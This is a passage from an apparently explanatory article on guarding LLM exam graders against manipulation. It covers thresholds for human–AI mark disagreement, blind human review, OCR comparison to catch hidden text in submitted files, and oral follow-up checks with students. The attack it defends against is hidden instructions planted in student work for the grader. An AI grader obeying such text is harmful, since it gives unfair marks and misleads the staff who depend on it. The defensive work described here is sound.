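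A stricter limit would catch more attacks but also more ordinary disagreement. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, two people marking the same computer-vision exam differed by an average of 2.6 marks out of 35, so a limit of 3 marks would probably send a large share of honest work to a third marker. A school should base its limit on the differences between its own markers.

The human marker should grade without seeing the model's mark, which might influence their own. In the course run by Hajizada and colleagues, staff reviewed every AI score before students received it, but they could see the score and the model's feedback while reviewing. Checking everything was feasible because the course had 24 students. The researchers haven't yet measured how long the reviews took, so it is unclear how much of the estimated ten hours of hand marking was saved by using AI.

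### What the reader sees and what the model receives

A human marker can't see text that doesn't appear on the page. For PDFs and word-processor files, software can turn each page into an image, read the visible words with optical character recognition, and compare them with the text the AI grader would extract from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text may be hidden.

The résumé study by Zhang and colleagues looked for the same kind of mismatch. Reading errors and unusual fonts can also cause such a mismatch, so staff should open the file before drawing a conclusion.

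A simpler approach is to give the model only the visible words, so that hidden text never reaches it. However, errors in character recognition could lead the model to deduct marks for spelling mistakes the student didn't make. An instruction in visible type would still reach the model, but anyone who read the essay could see it.

### Asking the student

A short conversation tests what the student knows instead of what the file contains. Karjus and colleagues suggest adding an oral examination or defence to probe understanding and authorship, or a brief scored task in which students justify parts of their argument. They didn't test either, so they give no estimate of how many false passes these checks would catch.

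Talking to each student in a course of 200 for five minutes would take nearly 17 hours. A school could instead talk to everyone whose work triggered a check and a random group of others, so that an invitation doesn't imply an accusation. The questions should be about the work, such as why the student chose an example or what the program does with an empty word. Some students explain themselves badly under pressure or in a second language, so a weak conversation should lead to a fresh human marking of the work, not an automatic fail.
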